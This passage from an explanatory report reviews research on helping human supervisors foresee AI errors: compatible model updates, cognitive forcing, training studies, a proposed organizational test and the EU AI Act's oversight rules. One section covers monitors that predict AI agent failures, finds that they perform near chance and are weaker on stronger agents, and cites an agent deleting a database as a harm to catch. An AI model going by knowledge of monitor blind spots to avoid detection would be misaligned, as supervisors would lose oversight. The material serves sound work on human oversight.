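Engineers can also simplify the pattern of an AI's errors. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues describe a game in which online workers and an AI called Marvin inspect objects for defects. Marvin's errors follow a rule, such as being wrong about every blue square. The researchers assigned the defects at random, so workers could not learn to spot them, but they could learn when to believe Marvin. Workers found this easier when the rule involved fewer features and had no exceptions.

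An update can make a user's knowledge of an AI's errors out of date. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to the hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate overall but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it for those patients, though she no longer should.

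The researchers had workers judge 150 objects each. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead use a method that was always right but left their pay unchanged. Halfway through, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update only removed errors, the teams did better. When it introduced errors where Marvin had been right, they did worse than with no update, because workers had to relearn the pattern of errors.

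The payments explain why. A worker who knows exactly when Marvin fails accepts only its right answers, which earns an average of 3.2 cents per object before the update and at most 3.4 cents after it. If all the new errors are on objects that Marvin used to get right, a worker who still follows the old pattern accepts right answers on 65% of objects and wrong ones on 15%. That worker earns an average of 0.2 cents per object, 3 cents less than before the update, even though Marvin is now more accurate.

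Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right. They calculated it for models that predict reoffending, unpaid loans and hospital deaths, comparing versions trained on 200 examples with versions trained on 5,000. The new versions were all more accurate overall, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. These were unusually large updates, so ordinary ones may be more compatible. The score doesn't show which cases the new version gets wrong. The hospital AI in the example makes only two errors in 100, so it could score no lower than about 98%, but both errors could be on the patients for whom the doctor trusts it most.

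Developers can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old system got right

A larger λ makes the new system keep more of the old system's correct answers. In the simulations, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy much more. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how well users know the old system. Those who never learned where it failed would do better with the most accurate version.

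### Slowing the user down

A different approach, called *cognitive forcing*, makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested it with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for its suggestion, and some saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply saw a suggestion with an explanation.

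The designs that reduced over-reliance most also got the worst ratings from users. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average, so these designs may do least for the people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it. Employees may also look for ways around a design they dislike.

A drop in over-reliance doesn't by itself show that people got better at spotting errors, since they may also have followed fewer correct suggestions. Jain and colleagues cite research in which walking people through an AI's work step by step reduced blind acceptance but could lead them to reject good answers. People who have already committed to an answer may also be reluctant to change it. To find out whether forcing raises d′, the ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, or only makes people more cautious, a study has to report how people respond to both kinds of suggestion.

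In Srivastava and colleagues' Mars landing study, some participants had to mark each of the six charts as good, bad or uncertain before making their first decision. This tended to increase mental demand and frustration but did not significantly improve their decisions. Learning about the weather helped more, probably because it gave people information about when the AI failed, whereas marking the charts made them work harder with the information they already had.

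Forcing people to form their own judgment before they see the AI's also takes time. A radiologist could write down an opinion first, but the driver in the San Antonio crash had about eight seconds to notice the stopped car. In fast work, people may have to stay involved throughout the task instead. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, reports early evidence from simulations that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they carry out actions together with it. But the AI saves people less work when a task requires more joint action.

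### Setting expectations before use

People often start with the wrong idea of how reliable an AI is, so designers can try to correct it before they use the AI. In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (2019), Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett studied an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was right only 50% of the time. They tried telling people how accurate it was, showing them examples of how it worked, and letting them adjust which kind of error it made. Preparing people for errors made them significantly more willing to accept the assistant.

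Greater acceptance of an assistant that is wrong half the time isn't obviously good. It may keep people from abandoning a useful tool out of disappointment, but it doesn't show that they can tell a real meeting request from a false one.

Kocielnik and colleagues also compared two equally accurate versions of the assistant, one designed to avoid missing requests and the other to avoid false alarms. People judged their accuracy very differently. Telling users which kind of error to expect could be more useful than telling them the assistant's overall accuracy. If they know that it rarely misses a request but often flags ordinary emails, they can check the emails it flags and ignore the rest.

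Another way to set expectations is to present an AI as a "black box", as Dreyfuss and Raux did. All such messages have to stay true as the AI changes, because a warning that it is poor at arithmetic becomes misleading if the next version is good at it.

### Letting a machine give the warning

A separate program can monitor an AI agent and warn when a run seems likely to fail. Developers of such monitors often report an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94, which is the chance that a failed run gets a higher risk score than a successful one. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the chest X-ray study.

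These figures can be misleading, according to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026). In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second a 90% risk would have an AUROC of 0.90, even though it uses no information about what the agent does during a run. Its predictions show which task is harder, but not which attempts at either task will fail.

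The researchers therefore collected records in which the same agent had attempted the same tasks several times, and compared failed and successful runs of each task. Monitors that had seen only the first few steps had an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is guessing. The students in the lander experiment would have scored about 0.61 on the AI's landings, though they saw at least half of each landing. Monitors that read the model's internal activity also did little better than guessing.

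In some of the records, warnings improved later in a run. For one set of coding agents, the warnings' AUROC rose from 0.52 after two steps to 0.65 after twenty. A late warning leaves less time to act, but it can still prevent harm if the damaging step comes at the end.

Failures were also harder to predict for stronger agents. Across 17 models, the AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out that the models also differed in other ways, so greater ability may not be the cause. If the pattern holds, better agents will fail less often, but their failures will be harder to predict.

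Knowing which tasks are hard helps people decide what to give an agent. In a replay of recorded runs with a fixed computing budget, the agent solved 162 of 500 tasks when they were chosen by estimated chance of success and computing use, and 53 when it took them in turn. The estimates came partly from another model's results on the same tasks, so the gain would probably be smaller for new kinds of work. Stopping runs early to save computing did not help. Simulations suggested that it would start to help only if the monitor's AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and for one set of tasks even perfect prediction didn't help on smaller budgets.

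This threshold applies when the goal is to save computing, where the worst outcome is a wasted run. A supervisor who wants to stop an agent from deleting a database could benefit from a less accurate monitor, because a failure would do much more harm than a needless interruption, but they would have to accept many false alarms. Suppose an agent fails on 10 of 100 runs, and the supervisor wants a warning for 8 of those failures. Under the bell-curve model, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.84 would also give about 25 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its warnings would be correct. With an AUROC of 0.55, it would give about 67 false alarms, and about 11% of the runs it flagged would fail, compared with 10% of all runs.

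The supervisor now has two systems to judge, the agent and the monitor. They need to know how often the monitor misses a failure, what kinds of failure it misses, and whether an update to the agent has changed either. If the monitor gives no warnings for a month, they may conclude that the agent is working well and stop watching, although the monitor may be unable to detect the agent's errors. Acting on every warning can also do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite research in which a monitor that predicted failure well in tests made an agent less successful, because the interruptions disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

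A warning's usefulness also depends on what the supervisor can do in response. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, found that users needed controls between full delegation and switching the agent off, and that few interfaces offered them. Suppose a supervisor can only stop the agent, and stopping a good run does as much harm as stopping a failing run prevents. The supervisor should then wait until failure is more likely than not. If they could prevent the same harm by pausing the agent to check its work, and a needless pause did only a tenth as much harm as a needless stop, they should step in once the chance of failure passed 9%.

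## Can training teach people to foresee an AI's errors?

In the lunar lander experiment, students who landed well were no better than the others at predicting landings, so teaching supervisors to do the AI's job may not help them foresee its errors. Trainees could instead practice the supervisor's task by guessing whether each attempt will succeed and then seeing the result.

### Practice at predicting

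In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tried this with a model that answers questions about pictures. Each online worker got a single question, such as "How many people are there?", with 100 different pictures. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted which of its 1,000 possible answers it would give. During the first 50 pictures, some workers on each task learned after every prediction what the model had done. The scores below come from the last 50, when nobody got feedback.

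| | Predicted whether the model would be right | Predicted its exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the most common response to that question | 58.3% | 31.4% |
| People who had no feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People who had feedback on 50 pictures | 75.8% | 51.1% |

(In the first column, the most common response is always "the model will be right".)

People learned that the model had habits they were unlikely to have guessed. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the picture showed, and it estimated the number of people in a picture from the rough layout of the scene.

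Accuracy alone can't show whether workers got better at spotting failures or just changed how often they predicted one. In an earlier study of the same model, *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked untrained people to predict whether the model would succeed on 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions. People predicted success 75% of the time, and 60% of their predictions were right. These averages imply that they foresaw about 30% of the failures and wrongly expected failure on about 21% of the successes, which gives a d′ (a measure of sensitivity) of only 0.27. Since untrained people could barely tell failures from successes, the gain from feedback is probably mostly a real gain in sensitivity. Untrained people also overestimated the model's ability to count, which is easy for people but was hard for models of that time.

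The 2018 experiment also tested three kinds of explanation: bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, and two kinds of map showing which parts of the picture had influenced it. None made a statistically significant difference, with or without feedback. The confidence bars may have contained too little information to help. A neural network trained on the same five numbers was right only 61% of the time about whether the model would succeed, hardly better than always predicting success. A network given the model's scores for all 1,000 answers reached 81%, so those scores contained signs of failure that the bars didn't show. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

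This is the best evidence that practice works, but the conditions favored the trainees. They practiced and were tested on the same question, so the result doesn't show that they could predict the model's answers to a new one. The model failed about 40% of the time, which gave them many failures to learn from, and they had no other task to do at the same time. Nobody measured how well they would have predicted a person's answers.

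The form of practice seems to matter too. In the 2017 work, some people trained on groups of 4 to 16 pictures to which the model had given the same answer, which made its habits easier to see. During training, they guessed its answer correctly 69% of the time, compared with 49% for people who trained on single pictures. But when later tested on single pictures, they were right only 42% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had trained on single pictures. Only 14 people trained on groups, but the result is a reason to make practice resemble the job and to be wary of judging a course by people's scores during it.

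### Choosing the examples

Random practice can miss the cases where an AI is weakest. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, had an algorithm choose the examples. It assumes that people apply the lesson of each example to similar cases and otherwise follow their old habits. It then picks examples one at a time, each time choosing the one whose lesson would most reduce the errors of the person and the AI together. Trainees worked through each example in four steps:

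1. They answered a question or let the AI answer it.
2. They saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and whether relying on the AI would have been the better choice.
3. They saw two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of similar questions.
4. They wrote a rule about when to rely on the AI, which they could look at again during the test.

The questions were about passages from Wikipedia. A simulated AI was always right on some of 11 topics, such as soccer or politics, and always wrong on the others. After nine examples, 50 trainees answered 15 new questions. They could hand a question to the AI, but had to decide before seeing its answer.

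Only 25 of the 50 trainees wrote down the right lessons. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, such as that the AI is good at questions about people, when the topic was musicians. Trainees averaged 58.2 on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. An untaught group, which had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers, averaged 57.6. Trainees with the right lessons scored 62.8 and those without them scored 53.5, but the lessons may not have caused that difference, because people who read carefully would probably do better at both the lessons and the test.

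The scores on the questions that trainees handed over are less encouraging. The AI was right on 7 of the 15, so someone who handed questions over at random would score about 47 on them. Trainees scored 51, a difference within the margin of error, and even those with the right lessons scored only 53. These averages imply that trainees gave the AI about 60% of the questions it would get right and 51% of those it would get wrong. The AI's errors followed a simple rule. Half the trainees had it in front of them in their own words but often didn't act on it.

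### Giving people the rules

Many trainees drew the wrong lessons, so the next step was to write the lessons for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated this in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. They first recorded how people performed on a task alone and when they chose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people should have used the AI more or less than they did. A language model described each group in a sentence. The algorithm searched for cases in the group that the description missed and cases outside the group that it wrongly included, and the language model used them to revise the description. In one example, "highways at night" became "uncongested highways at night" after the search found a city street full of cars.

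In each lesson, trainees judged one case and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw the description of the group the case belonged to, advice to use or ignore the AI for that group, and the accuracy of people and the AI on such cases. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

The researchers tested this on two tasks: saying whether a blurred road picture contained a traffic light, and answering multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

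| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, no lessons, but advice on whether to use it in each case | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons significantly improved accuracy on traffic lights, to 82.6%. People and the AI were about equally accurate on these pictures, so using the AI more often would not by itself have raised accuracy that high. People must have become better at choosing when to use it, or at reading blurred pictures. Another group practiced with feedback on cases chosen by a different method, without stated rules, and reached 80.4%. With about 50 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, so there is little evidence that the rules added much to the practice.

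The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5 was so much better than the people that there was less to teach, and because its explanations often already indicated when an answer was uncertain. Everyone in both experiments, trained or not, saw a summary of the AI's accuracy. The summary for traffic lights included the AI's accuracy on pictures with more than five lights (90%) and on those with one to four (62%). Lessons might help more when people don't get such a summary.

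### Letting trainees see the AI fail

Training can warn people that a system sometimes fails, or let them experience the failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. In their study, 24 people ran a process-control simulation with an automated aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some people saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

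People who had experienced misses relied less blindly on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the aid has given no warning. They made about as many commission errors as the others, in which a person acts on a wrong diagnosis. They learned that the aid could fail to warn them, but not to doubt its diagnoses. With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect on commission errors. Still, a course should probably include every kind of failure that supervisors need to catch.

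The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reaches more pessimistic conclusions. Simple practice can't overcome complacency, meaning poor monitoring of an automated system, and experts are prone to it as well as beginners. The review also concludes that training and instructions can't prevent *automation bias*, which leads people to make omission and commission errors when a decision aid is imperfect. The misses in Bahner and colleagues' training did reduce one kind of error, so training can probably reduce automation bias even if it can't prevent it entirely.

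The review also finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for people's attention. The workers who learned to predict the picture model had no other task. A driver might do equally well in a classroom and still miss the stopped car because they are looking at the navigation screen.

### Correcting people's view of their own skill

Supervisors also need to know how good their own judgment is. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) tested a short tutorial on this with 249 online workers, who solved two sets of six logic problems. For each problem, the workers chose an answer, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was right on four problems in each set. After each set, the workers estimated how many of their final answers were right. Between the sets, they all did four more problems, and about half of the workers received the tutorial, which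 showed them the correct answer to each of these problems and explained any mistake they had made.

Among the 87 people who got these corrections and had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error fell from 1.67 to 1.14 problems. Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because people selected for a bad estimate tend to make a better one next time. The comparison had no control group, so it is unclear how much.

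Knowing their own score better did not reliably help people use the AI:

| | Had underestimated their score: before | After | Had overestimated it: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were right | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Took correct advice when their own answer was wrong | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Kept a right answer when the advice was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

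The 37 people who had underestimated themselves took correct advice less often after the tutorial. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done made these people feel superior to the AI, but that wouldn't explain why they also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often. Luck may be a better explanation. People who underestimate their score have often just done unusually well, and are likely to do worse on the next set with or without a tutorial. The figures in the last row are also rough, because each set contained only two problems with wrong advice.

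The 50 people who had overestimated themselves seemed to improve, but the change did not meet the study's strict standard of significance. The researchers also compared everyone's second set, with and without the tutorial, and found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance. The tutorial may therefore have helped some people and harmed others, or done little to either. It also taught people about their skill at logic problems, and someone can judge that skill accurately without knowing how well they can predict the AI.

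### Supervisors as dog handlers

These courses lasted minutes. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes much longer training for people in charge of opaque AI systems, especially in the military, modeled on how handlers work with combat dogs. A handler can't explain why a dog does what it does, but learns from long experience when it is likely to misbehave.

Under this proposal, future supervisors would join while developers were still training the AI. They would study the data, see what mistakes the system made and how the developers corrected them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to let the AI act, and would be responsible for the results. Afterwards, they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong and have a say in any retraining.

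Much of this fits the experiments, since handlers would see many failures and learn their consequences. But Wood argues from analogy and everyday examples, such as tank commanders who sense that something is wrong with their vehicle, and doesn't test whether handlers predict an AI better than other people do.

Familiarity with an AI may lead people to trust it without helping them predict its behavior. Wood argues that familiarity makes behavior more predictable, but concedes in a footnote that the trust it creates may not, and that people also need some technical knowledge. Pet owners can often tell when something is wrong with their animal, but they aren't always good at predicting what it will do. A supervisor who has worked with a system for a year may trust it because it is reliable, because they can tell when it will fail, or just because they are used to it. They will know when to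 take over only if they can tell when it will fail.

Attachment can cause problems of its own. Wood cites a report of a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. The analogy is also limited because dogs and AIs fail differently. A dog may misbehave because it is frightened, which a person can learn to see, whereas an AI may fail because someone has tampered with its training data. A fault in one AI can also affect every machine that runs it. Developers can also replace an AI's model overnight, which has no equivalent in dogs.

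### How long does the training last?

Training people to foresee a model's errors helps only as long as the model keeps making the same kinds of errors. Compatible updates, which keep the old system's correct answers, can make the training useful for longer. Some lessons may also survive an update because different models share the same faults. In informal tests in 2017, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people who had learned to predict one model that answers questions about pictures could also predict another. Their model tended to answer "white" to questions about color because of its training data, and another model trained on the same data might well do the same. They still recommended familiarizing people with the model again after every major update.

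Such training is more practical when supervisors can see enough failures quickly. Suppose an AI fails on 5% of attempts and a supervisor watches 20 attempts a day. The supervisor would need about 20 working days to see 20 failures. If the developer replaced the model every two months, the supervisor would spend about half the time each model is in use learning how it fails.

Recorded attempts can shorten retraining. Before a new model goes into use, the developer could run it on a stored set of tasks, and supervisors could practice on those where its results differ from the old model's. In the 2018 experiment, people predicted success or failure 100 times in about ten minutes, so retraining can be quick where someone already knows the right answers. It will be much slower for work like reading chest X-rays, where an expert panel may first have to agree on the right answers.

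### A test that an organization could run

None of the experiments above shows whether a course makes supervisors better at predicting an AI compared with a person, and whether they know how well they predict. The following test is a proposal that combines parts of those studies with the design of the lander experiment:

1. Collect recordings of the AI and of several human operators doing the same kind of work, with the same share of failures, and stop each recording before the outcome is clear.
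2. Have trainees predict the outcome of, say, 50 AI attempts and 50 human attempts without feedback, and then estimate how many they got right in each set.
3. Give half the trainees the course, and let the other half spend the same time on ordinary work.
4. Repeat step 2 with attempts that nobody has seen before.
5. Compare d′, the threshold and the error in people's self-estimates before and after, for the AI and the human operators separately.

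The group without the course is there because people may improve just by taking the test twice, and because bad first scores tend to be followed by better ones. The human recordings help to show what the trainees have learned:

| Change compared with the group that had no course | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| d′ rises for the AI only | Trainees have learned how this AI fails |
| d′ rises equally for both | Trainees have learned more about the task in general |
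| d′ stays the same, but trainees predict more failures | Trainees have become warier, not better at predicting |
| d′ stays the same, but self-estimates rise | The course has given trainees confidence they haven't earned |

Fifty attempts per test are enough to evaluate a training course across a group of trainees, but too few to evaluate one trainee. With 20 failures and 30 successes in each set, one trainee's d′ could easily change by as much as 1 between the two tests by chance alone. Averaging over 40 trainees who respond in much the same way would make a change of about 0.2 detectable. Organizations should therefore be slow to certify or reject individual supervisors based on such a short test.

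A good result would show that people can foresee errors during the test, but they may not do so at work, where failures are rarer and people have other tasks to attend to. A second version of the test could include fewer failures and give trainees another task to do at the same time. The organization would also have to repeat the test after each major update, using recordings of the new model.

### What European law requires

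The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

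These duties don't apply yet. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it came into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers AI literacy and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The version adopted in 2024 required developers and organizations that use AI to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about it, and this duty has applied since February 2, 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a duty on governments to encourage training in AI literacy. Organizations should check the amended text of Article 4 rather than rely on the 2024 wording.

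Neither Article 14 nor Article 4, as adopted, requires evidence that supervisors can foresee a system's errors. A regulator might argue that oversight isn't effective without this ability, but Article 14 sets no test or minimum score. Telling supervisors about automation bias is no substitute for such evidence if instructions can't prevent the bias. A supervisor could explain the term perfectly and still predict the system's errors no better than chance (a d′ of zero).
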